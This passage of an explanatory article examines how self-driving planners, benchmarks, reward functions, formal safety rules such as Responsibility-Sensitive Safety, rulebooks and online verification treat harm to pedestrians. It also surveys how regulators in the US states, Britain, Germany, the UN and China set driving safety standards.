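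Pedestrians remain the least realistic road users in this test. In version 2, the surrounding vehicles brake for the tested car, but pedestrians follow their recorded paths even when a real person would hesitate, jump back or wave the car through.

### From benchmark to training target

Flaws in a benchmark matter more when developers train on its score, as several recent planners do with NAVSIM. *CLOVER* (2026) uses the version 1 score as its main measure of how good a planned path is. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* uses the separate component scores to guide training. *Driving on Registers* (2026) rates candidate paths by combining scores for collisions, progress and comfort, with adjustable weights. The measure also appears outside research papers. Autoware, an open-source driving software project, describes in *epdms metrics* how its software calculates the measure, including the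 term for at-fault collisions.

The definition of an at-fault collision helps determine what a planner trained this way learns to avoid. If the score doesn't penalize contact with the side of the car, it does little to train the planner to leave room for someone who might walk into that side.

Training on these scores still has an advantage over pure imitation, in which software learns to reproduce the path a human took. Imitation does not penalise collisions, so a path half a metre to the left of the human's counts as the same error whether that space is empty or has a cyclist in it. nuPlan's open-loop challenge scores planners this way, by their distance and heading error compared with the human, and has no collision term. A planned path can stray 5 metres from the human's, far enough to mount a pavement, and still get full marks for position.

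Other methods learn the reward from human driving or from people's choices between pairs of drives. These could capture judgments that designers find hard to write down, such as how much room to leave a child. But Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can check a learned reward without already knowing the correct one, and they consider trusting it blindly unacceptable for driving. Their test, which compares crashing with staying parked, would at least catch the worst errors.

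Self-play, in which copies of the learning driver provide the surrounding traffic, can produce a huge variety of encounters, but a designer still has to write the reward and decide how heavily to penalise a collision. One early self-play project in the 2021 survey penalised cars for having their turn signals on.

### Speed, severity and the victim

Most reward functions have treated all collisions alike. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that the simplest and most common form is a fixed penalty, which is the same for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. A few projects varied the penalty with the speed of the car, the damage or the type of road user. The review recommended combining a varying collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky driving, which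 would also penalize near misses.

Among the benchmarks, nuPlan calculates the energy of each at-fault collision and reports it separately for pedestrians and cyclists, vehicles, and objects, but leaves it out of the score, so hitting a child at 50 km/h and bumping a parked car at 5 km/h both score zero. CARLA's penalties depend on what the car hit but not on how fast the car was going.

The following year, Abouelazm and colleagues built a reward along the lines of the review. Their collision penalty is

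50 × (0.5 + 0.5 × v / v_max)

where v is the car's speed at impact and v_max, its top speed, is 6 metres per second. The penalty runs from 25 points at the lowest speeds to 50 at full speed, so braking before an unavoidable crash improves the score. Uber's software in 2018 did not brake hard in that situation. A separate term takes away points whenever the car gets too close to something for its speed, using distances adapted from a formal safety model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

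Cars were trained in the CARLA simulator to cross junctions without traffic lights, with three versions of the reward, and then tested on junctions they had not seen. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision.

| Reward | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and progress | 42.5% | 55.6% | 61.9% |
| The same, plus driving style and comfort | 35.5% | 53.9% | 62.7% |
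| The same, plus the risk term | 19.6% | 30.5% | 38.8% |

The risk term cut the collision rate from 51 percent to 30 percent on average. That is a drop of 21 percentage points, or about 40 percent in relative terms, though Abouelazm and colleagues describe it as a 21 percent decrease. All three versions had the same collision penalty, so the improvement came from penalising risk before an impact. In heavy traffic, adding only terms for driving style and comfort made almost no difference to collisions.

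The safest version left the road in 7 to 13 percent of runs, compared with at most 0.2 percent for the version without the risk term, presumably because it was steering away from other vehicles. The penalty for leaving the road was a fixed 50 points, the same as for a crash at full speed and more than for any slower crash. When a car must choose between hitting other vehicles and driving onto an empty verge, the crash should carry the larger penalty, although the existing penalties might be right if the car would drive onto a crowded pavement.

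They also removed the penalty for running out of time so that the car would wait. But the car still loses 0.125 points for each step it stands still, because it falls short of its target speed. Ignoring any discount on later rewards, the car loses as many points by waiting 200 steps as it does in the gentlest possible collision, so a milder form of the blocked-road problem remains.

The reward accounts for the severity of a collision only through the car's own speed. The collision penalty is the same for hitting a lorry or a concrete block, and would be the same for hitting a pedestrian, although the test scenes contained only vehicles and static obstacles. Abouelazm and colleagues also left out more complex traffic rules, such as yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks, because other researchers had already explored ways to formulate them.

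## Can harm avoidance be written as a formal rule?

Some engineers write safety as a rule rather than as a penalty for collisions in a reward function. The planner must follow the rule regardless of any benefit from breaking it, and the engineers try to prove mathematically that a car that follows the rule cannot cause a crash.

The proofs depend on assumptions about how other people will move. These may include that drivers never brake harder than a certain limit, or that pedestrians stay on the pavement. If someone acts outside these assumptions, the car may still avoid hitting that person, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

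### A formula for the gap between two cars

The best-known rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is one interpretation of the duty of care, which Prakken judged too general to encode.

They argue for using a proof because testing would require too much driving. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, and expect the public to demand machines a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start over whenever the planning software changed.

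RSS has five rules. In everyday language, they are:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between a car and the one ahead:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

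- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car must then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking it allows for from the front car.

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. Then

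d_min = 12.5 + 0.25 + 67.6 − 39.1 ≈ 41 metres

The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to respond and stop. The last is the distance the front car covers while it brakes.

The proof assumes the car starts at a safe distance. If the gap shrinks below d_min, the car has ρ seconds to respond, and must then brake at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula makes d_min just large enough for the car to do this without hitting the one in front. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies to the rest of the drive. RSS has similar definitions for sideways movement and for junctions. The car checks each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit.

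Now suppose the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. The rear car would need a gap of 49 metres but has only 41. If it brakes no harder than its required minimum, it hits the front car at about 32 km/h. Under RSS the front car is responsible, because it braked harder than the rules allow.

A larger b_max would cover this case but lengthen every gap. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as standing still, and the gap in this example would grow to 80 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the values, because they determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

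### Who is responsible when RSS fails to prevent a crash?

Under RSS, a road user causes a collision by failing to respond as the rules require, and RSS guarantees that the car will never cause one in this sense. If every road user complied, no collisions could happen. Fault under RSS depends on what each road user did before the collision, whereas in nuPlan it depends mainly on which part of the car made contact. The RSS approach is closer to how a court would reason.

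The fifth rule of RSS requires the car to do more than avoid blame. If another driver drifts towards the car and doesn't correct, the car must brake or move over, even though the other driver is in the wrong, provided it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else.

RSS protects pedestrians with the same kind of distance, but the numbers differ and the rule also depends on who has priority. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street. In one example, a car must be able to stop at least half a metre from a person standing on such a street. On some other roads with a pavement, cars have priority and may drive as though a person on the pavement will stay there. If she steps out while the car is far enough away to stop, it must stop, but if she steps out later and the car hits her, the car is not responsible.

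On a road where cars have priority, RSS does not require a car to respond to the person who steps off the kerb mid-block until she enters the road. The duty of due care is broader, because it may require a driver to slow down before then.

RSS has a similar gap for people the car can't see. If the car had to plan for a road user in every hidden place, moving at any speed, it could never pull out past a building, because a fast enough car might be coming. RSS therefore lets it ignore "unreasonable" situations, which include hidden vehicles above a set speed. For a child behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that the self-driving car can assume the hidden pedestrian will not cut in.

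Under that assumption, the fourth rule does little to protect the child. But RSS's limits on hidden road users can be adjusted from place to place, so a regulator could require cars to expect children to run out near a school. The mathematics would still work, but cars would have to pass the school much more slowly.

### A standard for assumptions

IEEE, a professional body for engineers that publishes technical standards, has tried to make such assumptions explicit. Its 2022 standard, IEEE 2846, sets a minimum list of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that a developer must consider in certain driving scenarios. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022), the assumptions concern kinematic properties (how people and vehicles move) and cover pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles.

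*Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022), a white paper written to support the standard, justifies it by arguing that relying on adherence to traffic rules "is not enough" for automated vehicles to take part in traffic and outperform human drivers.

Developers still need values for the assumptions, and IEEE's recommended practice 3321 (2024) describes ways to find them, update them as a scene changes and check them. IEEE's working group states that following this guidance does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. IEEE has since amended standard 2846 (2846a-2025).

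An explicit assumption is easier to challenge than one hidden in code. If a developer states the maximum acceleration it assumes for pedestrians, a regulator can compare that limit with measurements of children running. But a developer could state an assumption clearly and still choose a bad value.

### Rulebooks

The developers of RSS prove that a car obeying the RSS rules never causes a crash. Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, instead expected that a car will sometimes have to break a rule. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, each rule is a formula that measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might multiply the seconds spent above the limit by the excess speed.

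One proposed harm rule measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid hitting someone still has a reason to brake.

The designer ranks the rules. If the ranking is complete, the planner compares outcomes on the highest rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top, with comfort and progress at the bottom, and leave the other priorities open to discussion. They think regulators, not engineers, should settle the priorities on safety and liability after public debate.

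Suppose a designer ranks traffic law below human safety and above comfort. A person weighing 70 kg runs into the car's lane, too close for the car to stop. A double line separates the lane from the oncoming lane, which is empty. The planner finds three options.

| Option | Energy transferred to a person | Time across the line | Peak sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 2,240 joules | 0 seconds | 0 m/s² |
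| Swerve gently | 0 joules | 2.0 seconds | 3 m/s² |
| Swerve sharply | 0 joules | 1.4 seconds | 5 m/s² |

The first figure assumes that the car hits the person at 8 metres per second and throws them forward at the same speed. The harm rule eliminates braking in lane. The two swerves tie on harm, so the planner compares them on traffic law and picks the sharp swerve, which spends less time across the line. It does not compare them on comfort, which ranks below traffic law. If the designer had reversed that order, the car would have swerved gently.

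Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. They estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore fully would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

#### Ranking fault above impact speed

A rulebook can also rank avoiding blame above avoiding harm. In one planning test, the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it was certain to hit one of them.

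When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When the rulebook treated at-fault collisions as worse than those caused by others, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, at about 4 metres per second by a rough calculation. Swerving would have led to a slower collision, but the car would have been at fault.

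A designer could avoid this by ranking the energy transferred to people above both collision rules, so that fault would matter only when the options were equally harmful. There is still an argument for protecting someone driving correctly in their own lane from a car that swerves into them. But a designer who wants that protection should state it as a rule about bystanders, because a rule about fault also protects the manufacturer from liability.

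#### When a tiny risk outranks everything

The swerve example was simple because each option had a known outcome, whereas a planner in real traffic has only probabilities. If it ranks options by expected harm, it will keep choosing lower speeds. For example, driving past a quiet pavement at 25 mph might carry a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting a 70 kg person with about 4,400 joules, which gives an expected harm of about four millionths of a joule. The figure is slightly lower at 24 mph, so the planner chooses 24, however late the passengers are. The same reasoning favours 23 over 24, and so on until the car is parked, unless parking is also risky.

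The designer can treat any expected harm below a threshold as zero. The car can then drive, but the harm rule does not favor the safer of two options when both fall below the threshold. Alternatively, the designer can give harm and progress equal rank and add up their scores with weights, which rulebooks already allow. Enough progress would then again outweigh a given amount of harm, as in a reward function.

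It would make sense to combine the two: set a ceiling on risk that no gain in progress can override, and weigh risk against progress below that ceiling. People would still disagree about the ceiling and the weights, but they could at least see both.

### Keeping a way out

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW developed a third approach, called online verification. The software checks each plan while the car is driving, instead of relying on a proof completed beforehand. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

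1. The car's ordinary planner proposes a path.
2. The safety software calculates everywhere that each nearby road user could be over the next few seconds, given any lawful movement.
3. It looks for a fallback that branches off the proposed path, avoids all those places and brings the car to a safe state, such as a standstill.
4. If it finds one, the car may follow the proposed path as far as the branch. If not, the car carries out the fallback it stored in the previous cycle.

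The car therefore always has a plan that the software has checked. The ordinary planner can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, because the car follows only the parts of the network's plans that pass the check.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports 127 driving experiments with a BMW test car. In some, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and weaved without reacting to a foam obstacle. The safety software's fallback stopped the car or steered it round the obstacle. Pek also tested the software in simulation, using traffic recorded around Munich and a planner that ignored other road users. The software intervened often, and the simulated car still turned left safely at a busy junction.

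The car also becomes more cautious if the programmers forget a traffic rule that limits other people's movements, because the software then predicts more possible movements than the law allows. With most specifications, leaving something out makes the system less cautious.

### When someone moves unlawfully

Pek defines a plan as safe if it avoids a collision no matter what lawful action other people take. Pek writes that if a collision does occur, someone else must therefore have broken a traffic rule. Like RSS, the method guarantees that the car won't be to blame, but a person who breaks a rule can still be hurt.

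Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume that vehicles follow the rules against reversing along a lane or moving into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a vehicle breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that vehicle alone and predicts a wider range of movements for it.

Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, extended this to people on foot. The software first assumes that pedestrians will keep to pavements and to crossings where they have priority. It changes its prediction if someone is walking towards the road too fast to stop at the kerb, taking 0.6 metres per second squared as the rate at which people slow down. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second then needs

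1.4² / (2 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6 metres

to stop. Ignoring measurement error, the software begins to allow for her stepping out when she is about 1.6 metres from the kerb, a little over a second before she gets there. This is a real improvement on waiting until she is in the road. At 48 km/h, a second's warning is worth 13 metres.

The method is weaker for someone who is standing still and suddenly runs. The same limit of 0.6 metres per second squared applies to speeding up, so the software predicts that a standing person will cover at most 30 centimetres in the first second. The pedestrian examples in RSS use 2 metres per second squared, which gives one metre. The software raises its limit once it measures a faster movement, but by then some of the available time has passed. Koschi and colleagues found that their predictions contained every recorded movement of 11 pedestrians, all of whom were walking.

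They suggest that a separate program could recognise a child playing by the road and drop the assumption of lawful behaviour in advance. Pek did something like this by hand for one of the recorded scenes, in which a man looking at his phone walked along the pavement and then crossed in front of the car. Pek had removed the rule against crossing from the prediction for that man before he stepped out, and the simulated car slowed down in time. The test shows that the fallback works when the prediction allows for jaywalking, but not that the car would have recognised the man as a likely jaywalker.

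If another road user moves unlawfully, the car's stored fallback may no longer be safe, because the software checked it only against lawful movements. Carrying it out will often still help, since most fallbacks involve braking. The software can also look for a new fallback, but there may not be a safe one.

Newer work keeps the same condition. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system in which a large language model suggests driving decisions and a similar check rejects unsafe ones. The system guarantees that the car avoids collisions as long as other road users behave in ways that fit the assumed traffic rules and the model. The check makes it much safer to let a language model choose manoeuvres, but it gives no new guarantee to someone who crosses unlawfully.

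### A person six metres ahead

Suppose a car is passing a row of parked vans at 25 mph, which is the speed limit, and a person may emerge into its path 6 metres ahead. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier parked-van example (0.5 seconds and 7 metres per second squared), it can stop in time only if its speed v, in metres per second, satisfies

0.5v + v² / 14 ≤ 6

The highest speed that does is about 6.3 metres per second, or 14 mph.

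| Speed | Distance covered before braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 mph | 3.1 metres | none |
| 20 mph | 4.5 metres | about 17 mph |
| 25 mph | 5.6 metres | about 24 mph |
| 30 mph | 6 metres | 30 mph |

At 25 mph the car is 40 centimetres from the person when it starts to brake, so braking makes almost no difference. Faster computers would help, but with no reaction time the car would still hit the person at about 14 mph. To avoid a collision by braking, the car has to slow down before anyone appears.

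RSS would allow 25 mph here if the car may assume that nobody will run out from behind a van. If someone did and was hit, the crash would count as an "unreasonable situation" for which the car was not responsible. A stricter assumption would limit the car to about 14 mph.

In a rulebook, the preferred speed depends on whether the planner's predictions include a person the sensors haven't seen. If they don't, the harm rule scores 25 mph and 14 mph equally, and a lower-ranked rule about progress puts 25 mph first. If they do, the harm rule ranks 14 mph above 25 mph and, without a threshold, ranks a standstill above both.

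*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes how online verification can also cover hidden road users. But if the software assumes that hidden pedestrians will obey the law, it will rule out this pedestrian entering the road and approve 25 mph.

All three methods can therefore produce either speed, depending on what the designer assumes about the space between the vans. The proofs don't help the designer choose that assumption.

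### How much caution is reasonable?

Proponents have a strong argument against making cars assume the worst. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes a car in dense traffic that expects every other driver to try to hit it. The car would predict a collision every few seconds and could hardly move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that human drivers also rely on assumptions.

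But the drawbacks of caution vary a lot. Slowing from 25 to 14 mph adds about 14 seconds over 200 metres of parked vans, which seems acceptable on a street where children play. If the car drove this slowly across a whole city, passengers would notice the delay, and the drivers behind might overtake dangerously.

A car can sometimes reduce the danger without slowing down. If it moves one metre further from the vans, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second is visible for another 0.7 seconds before reaching its path. At 25 mph this adds 8 metres to the 6 the car has for stopping, and the impact speed falls from 24 mph to about 6. This option requires empty space on the car's other side, but a rule that covers only speed would leave it out even when the space is there.

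*Automated Driving Safety*, a conference paper on minimum lateral distances to pedestrians, observes that even safe drivers balance the risk of hitting a hidden pedestrian against the speed of traffic. It proposes using accident statistics to set an explicit limit on that risk. That limit would give a rulebook the threshold it needs and provide a value for the assumption in RSS. Manufacturers may be reluctant to adopt it, because they would have to state openly how often a car is allowed to hit someone who steps out.

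Online verification can also be too cautious when the fallback takes a long time. The longer it takes, the further other road users could move before it ends, until their predicted positions fill the road and the software rejects nearly every plan. Gentle braking makes the fallback longer. The 2018 work on hidden road users used a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared as a compromise. In the example with the vans, braking at that rate would lower the safe speed from 14 to just under 12 mph.

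The Munich researchers say their method doesn't make cars drive too cautiously. Matthias Althoff, quoted by TUM (2020), said the safety software caused no loss of driving performance in simulations. Pek asked 31 people to try an automatic cruise control in a driving simulator, with and without the safety software. With the software, they felt significantly safer in four of five motorway scenarios and rated the cruise control significantly more comfortable in three.

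The comparison was not quite fair, because only the version with the safety software received information about vehicles cutting in. All five scenarios were emergencies, so they provide little evidence about needless braking in ordinary driving. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, Benjamin Heydecker, a transport researcher at University College London, described the method more cautiously, as ensuring collision-free travel "in certain specified road and traffic environments".

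### What if the car misses someone?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle perception errors separately from the RSS rules, by requiring at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object. If each system failed dangerously about once in 32,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. They calculate that developers could check this rate with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion.

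This saving in test data depends on the two systems failing independently. Heavy rain may blind a camera and also weaken a lidar's signal, and two programs trained on similar data may both fail to recognise someone crouching in the road. If failures tend to coincide, multiplying the two failure rates greatly understates the danger, and measuring how often they coincide takes far more data.

Online verification handles small errors better. The software predicts from a range of possible positions and speeds, and in the tests by Koschi and colleagues it allowed for position errors of up to almost a metre. Online verification may also tolerate some wrong labels. Uber's software classified Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle in the next lane and predicted that she would stay there. The Munich assumptions allow a vehicle to change into a lane going the same way, so the predicted positions could have included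 the Uber car's lane despite the wrong label.

Neither method protects a person whom the software no longer tracks at all. RSS forbids a stationary car to start moving while its distance to another road user is unsafe. That rule would have kept the Cruise robotaxi stopped after the impact in San Francisco, but only if its software had still been tracking the woman underneath.

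## What do regulators require beyond obeying traffic law?

A formal safety rule protects a child hidden behind a parked van only if someone has chosen a cautious assumption about people the car cannot see. Engineers often want regulators to make that choice. Texas and Arizona leave it to companies and mainly require that an automated vehicle be able to obey traffic law. Britain and the UN also set a general safety standard, which covers far more situations but rarely states what a car must do in a particular one.

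### Texas and Arizona

Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a vehicle may drive itself on a Texas road only if it is "capable of operating in compliance with applicable traffic and motor vehicle laws". It also needs insurance, a recording device and the ability to reach a stable stop if the automated driving system fails. A company must get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or goods with no human driver.

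To get an authorisation, the company files a written statement that its vehicles meet these conditions. If the application is in order, the department must approve it, and the authorisation never expires. The act does not provide for a driving test. It took effect on 1 September 2025, although TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that agencies did not have to start enforcing it immediately.

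The Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles* uses nearly the same wording: "capable of complying with all applicable traffic and motor vehicle safety laws". Companies again submit a written statement, and the state can order them to stop if the documents are missing, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*.

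These phrases cover more than speed limits and stop signs. Arizona's traffic law includes the duty to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians, so a car that cannot take due care is not capable of complying. But the required proof is weak, because a company can satisfy the state by signing a statement, without demonstrating due care to anyone.

Texas also has a power that doesn't depend on a traffic offence. The department can use it only if a vehicle is "not in safe operational condition" and its operation "endangers the public", meaning that it has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. If a car injures someone while working as designed, the company could argue that the car was in safe condition.

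The procedure is also slow. The department must first give the company a reasonable period to correct the problem, and a suspension takes effect only after a final decision. If the company asks for a hearing and the state doesn't hold one within 60 days, the company automatically regains its authorisation. By contrast, the department can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork.

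Arizona's equivalent power applies when evidence indicates that a vehicle is "likely not in safe mechanical condition" (Justia, *2025 Arizona Revised Statutes*, 2025). This wording fits a worn brake better than it fits software that drives too fast past parked cars.

### California's permits and notices

California requires companies to hold a permit, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend, as it did with Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. One of the DMV's April 2026 rule changes addresses the problem that police who stop a driverless car have no driver to ticket. Since 1 July, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an officer who sees an apparent traffic violation may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

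State officials, quoted by CDLLife, expect the notices to improve accountability for "AV traffic law compliance". The notices will provide a useful record of red lights run and junctions blocked, but probably less information about careless driving within the speed limit, because an officer at the roadside can't easily tell what the car had detected or how it would have reacted.

Another new power, which matters more for preventing injuries, lets the California DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed and weather conditions "when necessary for public safety", according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department could make one company's cars drive more slowly near schools without taking them all off the road. Companies must also report the miles their vehicles travel, which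 regulators need to calculate crash rates.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel both "safely" and "legally". The government must explain what "safely" means in a Statement of Safety Principles. It must design these principles to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall.

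The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June (*Automated vehicles*, 2026), and the consultation on safety principles closed on 9 September (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The full regulatory framework should follow by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport*, 2026).

The standard is higher than it may sound, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such people drive a tenth of all miles and crash five times as often as careful drivers. The average crash rate is then

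0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

times the careful rate. A system that only matched the average would crash 40 percent more often than a careful driver.

Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a standard above careful and competent. The department decided against it because nobody had defined a higher standard that it could measure, extra requirements might delay vehicles that would make the roads safer, and it wanted to match the UN's wording.

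The draft has ten principles. The first is to follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users. Others require vehicles to respond "proactively" to potential hazards, adapt to road conditions and interact safely with vulnerable road users. The sixth requires them to improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This would rule out Koopman and Widen's hypothetical automation, which halves total deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. The government would still have to decide how much extra risk to a group such as cyclists is acceptable.

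#### Why there is no target number

Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). For a fleet with no deaths to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below r, it needs

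n ≈ 3 / r

miles. If careful drivers caused one death per 200 million miles, a fleet would need about 600 million miles without a death. Regulators cannot have that evidence before they let the fleet onto the road.

The department therefore wants to assess behaviour. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle-approval agency have adapted the framework that examiners use for learner drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

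This makes a vague phrase much easier to apply, and an examiner can criticise a risky pass even when nobody gets hurt. But an examiner can judge only the situations that come up, and a car might drive flawlessly for a day without meeting a child who runs into the road. The department also expects to use evidence from simulations and test tracks, where testers can create that situation.

### Germany's order of priorities

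Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, which amended its Road Traffic Act, requires a vehicle to be able to follow traffic rules by itself and to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the vehicle cannot avoid causing some harm, the system must take account of the importance of each thing it could harm and give human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not choose between them by personal characteristics such as age.

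This is a short rulebook of the kind Censi and colleagues proposed, with a legislature setting the top of the ranking. The ranking determines whether a car should hit a parked van to avoid a person, but it applies only once some harm has become unavoidable, so it doesn't determine how fast the car should have been going beforehand.

The law also requires the vehicle to enter a minimal-risk state if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. This makes its behaviour predictable, but a car that stops whenever passing a broken-down lorry would mean crossing a solid line may block the road for everyone else.

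### The UN regulation and China's standard

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted two texts setting global rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft becomes law six months later unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. Countries in the other agreement each decide whether to put the global technical regulation into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can decline by giving written reasons.

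Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the draft global technical regulation. Its most direct requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If the system can't avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's 2018 software would have failed the second requirement because it did not brake hard when braking could soften an impact but not prevent it.

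The first is harder to apply because it depends on what counts as causing a collision. A manufacturer that uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could argue that a child who ran into the road was responsible. UN Regulation 185, as the Department for Transport quotes it, also sets a broader standard, requiring an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", who would try to avoid even collisions that someone else causes.

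#### What a safety case contains

The UN rules set no numerical thresholds for performance. In the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after launch and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a child behind a parked van, part of one might run as follows:

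- Claim: the system does not create an unreasonable risk for people who step out between parked vehicles.
- Argument: it slows down or moves over when parked vehicles block its view, so that it can usually stop in time.
- Evidence: simulations at many speeds and distances, track tests with a child-sized dummy, and records of how the car drove on real streets.

A good reviewer would then ask what "usually" means and whether children in the simulation ran as fast as real children do. The manufacturer must state in the safety case the assumption that the proofs left unspecified.

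Approval tests can neglect pedestrians. The European Transport Safety Council complained that the European Union's draft tests for fully automated vehicles were "primarily focused" on other vehicles, even though the rules covered city streets (ETSC's feedback on the draft). The EU regulation does require manufacturers to document that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users (EUR-Lex). Without enough pedestrian tests, an authority would have to rely on those documents.

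Regulators are still working out how to apply the UN standard. An agenda on GlobalAutoRegs for a meeting starting on 7 December 2026 includes how to assess a competent and careful driver. Regulators are also writing a guidance document on what evidence manufacturers should provide, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

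China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day as the UN's notification. It covers systems that drive themselves but may call on a human to take over, and systems that need no human within their ODD. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told the UN working group that the national rules built on the UN draft but added more detailed provisions. The added detail should make compliance easier to check, provided the extra provisions cover the people most at risk.

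### Federal law in the United States

Federal vehicle-safety law already sets a general standard by defining safety in terms of "unreasonable risk". Consumer Reports (2026) points out that NHTSA applies it mostly through its powers over defects and vehicles that violate federal standards. A defect doesn't have to involve a traffic offence, so NHTSA can investigate a car that moves off with someone underneath even if it never breaks a speed limit, and the manufacturer may have to recall it.

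This protects people whom more specific rules don't cover, but it usually takes effect after something has gone wrong. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve them before sale. In early 2026 there was no federal standard for how an ADS drives.

The automatic emergency braking standard, due in 2029 or possibly 2031, is the closest thing to a specific harm-avoidance requirement. It covers new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds when loaded. In the pedestrian tests, which use speeds below the standard's 45 mph ceiling, the car must not touch the dummy. In one test, a child-sized dummy comes out from behind parked vehicles in daylight as the car approaches at up to 50 km/h (31 mph).

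Congress has considered requiring a safety case, in which a manufacturer would argue with evidence that its system poses no "unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury" (BillTrack50, 2026). The requirement is in the SELF DRIVE Act, which was introduced in the House on 5 February 2026 (text in Bill Sponsor, *H. R. 7390*, 2026). PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) gives 30 September 2027 as the deadline for the detailed rules.

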